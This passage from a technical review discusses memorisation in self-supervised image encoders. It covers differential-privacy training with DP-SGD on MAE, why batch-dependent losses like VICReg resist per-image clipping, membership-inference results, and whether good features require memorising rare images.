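Differential privacy limits the influence of each image without removing any images. The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates a separate gradient for each image and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C*. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to *C*. Adding or removing one image changes the sum by at most *C*, so the noise can hide that image's effect. More noise lowers the privacy parameter ε.

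Wang and colleagues trained a small MAE model on CIFAR-10 in this way for 1,000 epochs:

| Privacy parameter | SSLMem | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.307 | 69.40% |
| ε = 20 | 0.182 | 54.22% |
| ε = 8 | 0.107 | 33.66% |

At ε = 8, the score fell by about two-thirds and accuracy by about half. Feldman's limit on memorisation for classifiers, $e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta$, is nearly 3,000 at this ε, but the score cannot exceed 1, so the formal guarantee doesn't explain the lower score. The limit is informative only when ε is below about 0.69.

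The score may have fallen largely because the encoder learned less. In an experiment without privacy protection, Wang and colleagues hid 90% of each picture instead of 75%. SSLMem fell from 0.307 to 0.249 and accuracy from 67.4% to 58.8%, a drop of about 0.007 in SSLMem for each percentage point of accuracy lost. With private training, the drop per point was 0.008 at ε = 20 and 0.006 at ε = 8. By this rough comparison, private training reduced memorisation about as much as any other change that lowered accuracy by the same amount would have.

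Private training could reduce performance less with more data. The method, which Yu and colleagues developed for MAE in 2023, uses very large batches, and CIFAR-10 was too small for them. In a larger batch, the sum of the gradients can grow while the noise needed to hide one image stays the same.

The MAE results apply only partly to VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO. Noise limits the influence of single images in any method, and unusual images are probably valuable to all of them. But MAE does not match crops through a wide projector, where VICReg stores most of its links between backgrounds and objects, so the MAE results don't show how much accuracy VICReg would lose if training suppressed those links.

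### Why private training suits some losses badly

DP-SGD suits MAE because MAE's loss is a sum of per-image losses, so leaving out one image does not affect the gradients of the others. VICReg's variance and covariance terms depend on the whole batch, so one image can change the gradients of all the others.

Replacing one image in a VICReg batch can change the gradients of the others, even if the length of each image's own gradient is limited. For example, if four images have the values −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 for one output number, their standard deviation is about 0.12. This is below VICReg's threshold of 1, so the variance term pushes each value away from the average with a slope of about 0.29. If an image with the value 3 replaces the fourth, the standard deviation rises to about 1.5 and the variance term drops to zero, which removes the push on the other three images although they have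 not changed.

Barlow Twins has the same problem because each of its correlations uses every image in the batch. In SimCLR, each image is a negative for all the others. The newer regularisers in LeJEPA and DINOv2 also compare images within a batch.

Limiting the gradient of the whole batch instead of each image's gradient would be a simple workaround, but it would greatly weaken the useful signal relative to the noise. One image could then change almost the entire gradient, so the noise would have to be as large as before, while the signal could be up to 1,024 times smaller with a batch of 1,024 images.

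DINO should be easier to train privately, at least with a transformer, which needs no batch normalisation. With the teacher and centre fixed, its loss compares only views of the same image. The centre is an average over the batch and would need its own noise, which might be a problem because it has 65,536 numbers. BYOL's loss also treats images separately, but batch normalisation in its networks makes each image's output depend on the rest of the batch.

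Zhu and colleagues report that differential privacy, early stopping and a narrower range of crop sizes were all effective defences against PartCrop. Narrowing the range might also reduce déjà vu memorisation, since fewer very small crops would mean fewer chances to match a patch of water with a swan. PartCrop tests for membership, though, so its results do not show whether such associations would weaken.

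### Do good features require memorisation?

Wang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that encoders need memorisation to do well on later tasks. They support this with a theoretical argument about rare images. Suppose training brings all views of a rare image *x* within a distance *c* of each other. Let *z* be a new image at a distance β from the closest view of *x*, and let *L* be the most by which the encoder can stretch distances. Then

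$$d\big(f(x),f(z)\big)\le L\beta+c.$$

With *L* = 2, β = 0.05 and *c* = 0.1, the two vectors are at most 0.2 apart. A classifier can then recognise the new image from its similarity to the rare one. If the encoder had not trained on *x*, *c* might not be small.

The bound depends on how well the encoder aligns the views of *x*, however it learned to do so. An encoder that learned to align them equally well from other photographs would have the same bound but an SSLMem score near zero. The argument therefore explains why memorising a rare image can help when the encoder has no better way to align its views, as Feldman's argument does for labels.

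When Wang and colleagues tracked MAE during training on CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off after a few hundred epochs but memorisation, as measured by SSLMem, kept rising. Stopping at that point would have reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. Liu and Qu found that stopping early enough to weaken EncoderMI did lower accuracy on later tasks, so the effect on accuracy depends on how early training stops.

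Some of Sun and colleagues' results do not fit their claim that better encoders leak more. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, MoCo v2 and v3 had almost the same nearest-neighbour accuracy (52.3% and 52.1%), but EncoderMI's accuracy rose from 59.2% on v2 to 74.7% on v3. With a small transformer, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 41.6% with MoCo v1 to 50.9% with v2, while EncoderMI's accuracy stayed near chance (51.8% and 51.5%).

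Hyperparameter sweeps by Meehan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for VICReg and SimCLR. Changing VICReg's invariance weight or SimCLR's temperature sharply reduced déjà vu memorisation and left ImageNet accuracy roughly the same. At least some of what these methods store about individual photographs is therefore unnecessary for learning good features.

The sweeps do not rule out a loss of accuracy on rare subjects. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of photographs in each class, and average accuracy on it could hide a loss on the few unusual images that benefit most from memorisation. Testing VICReg encoders with different invariance weights on a collection with many rare species would show whether this loss occurs.
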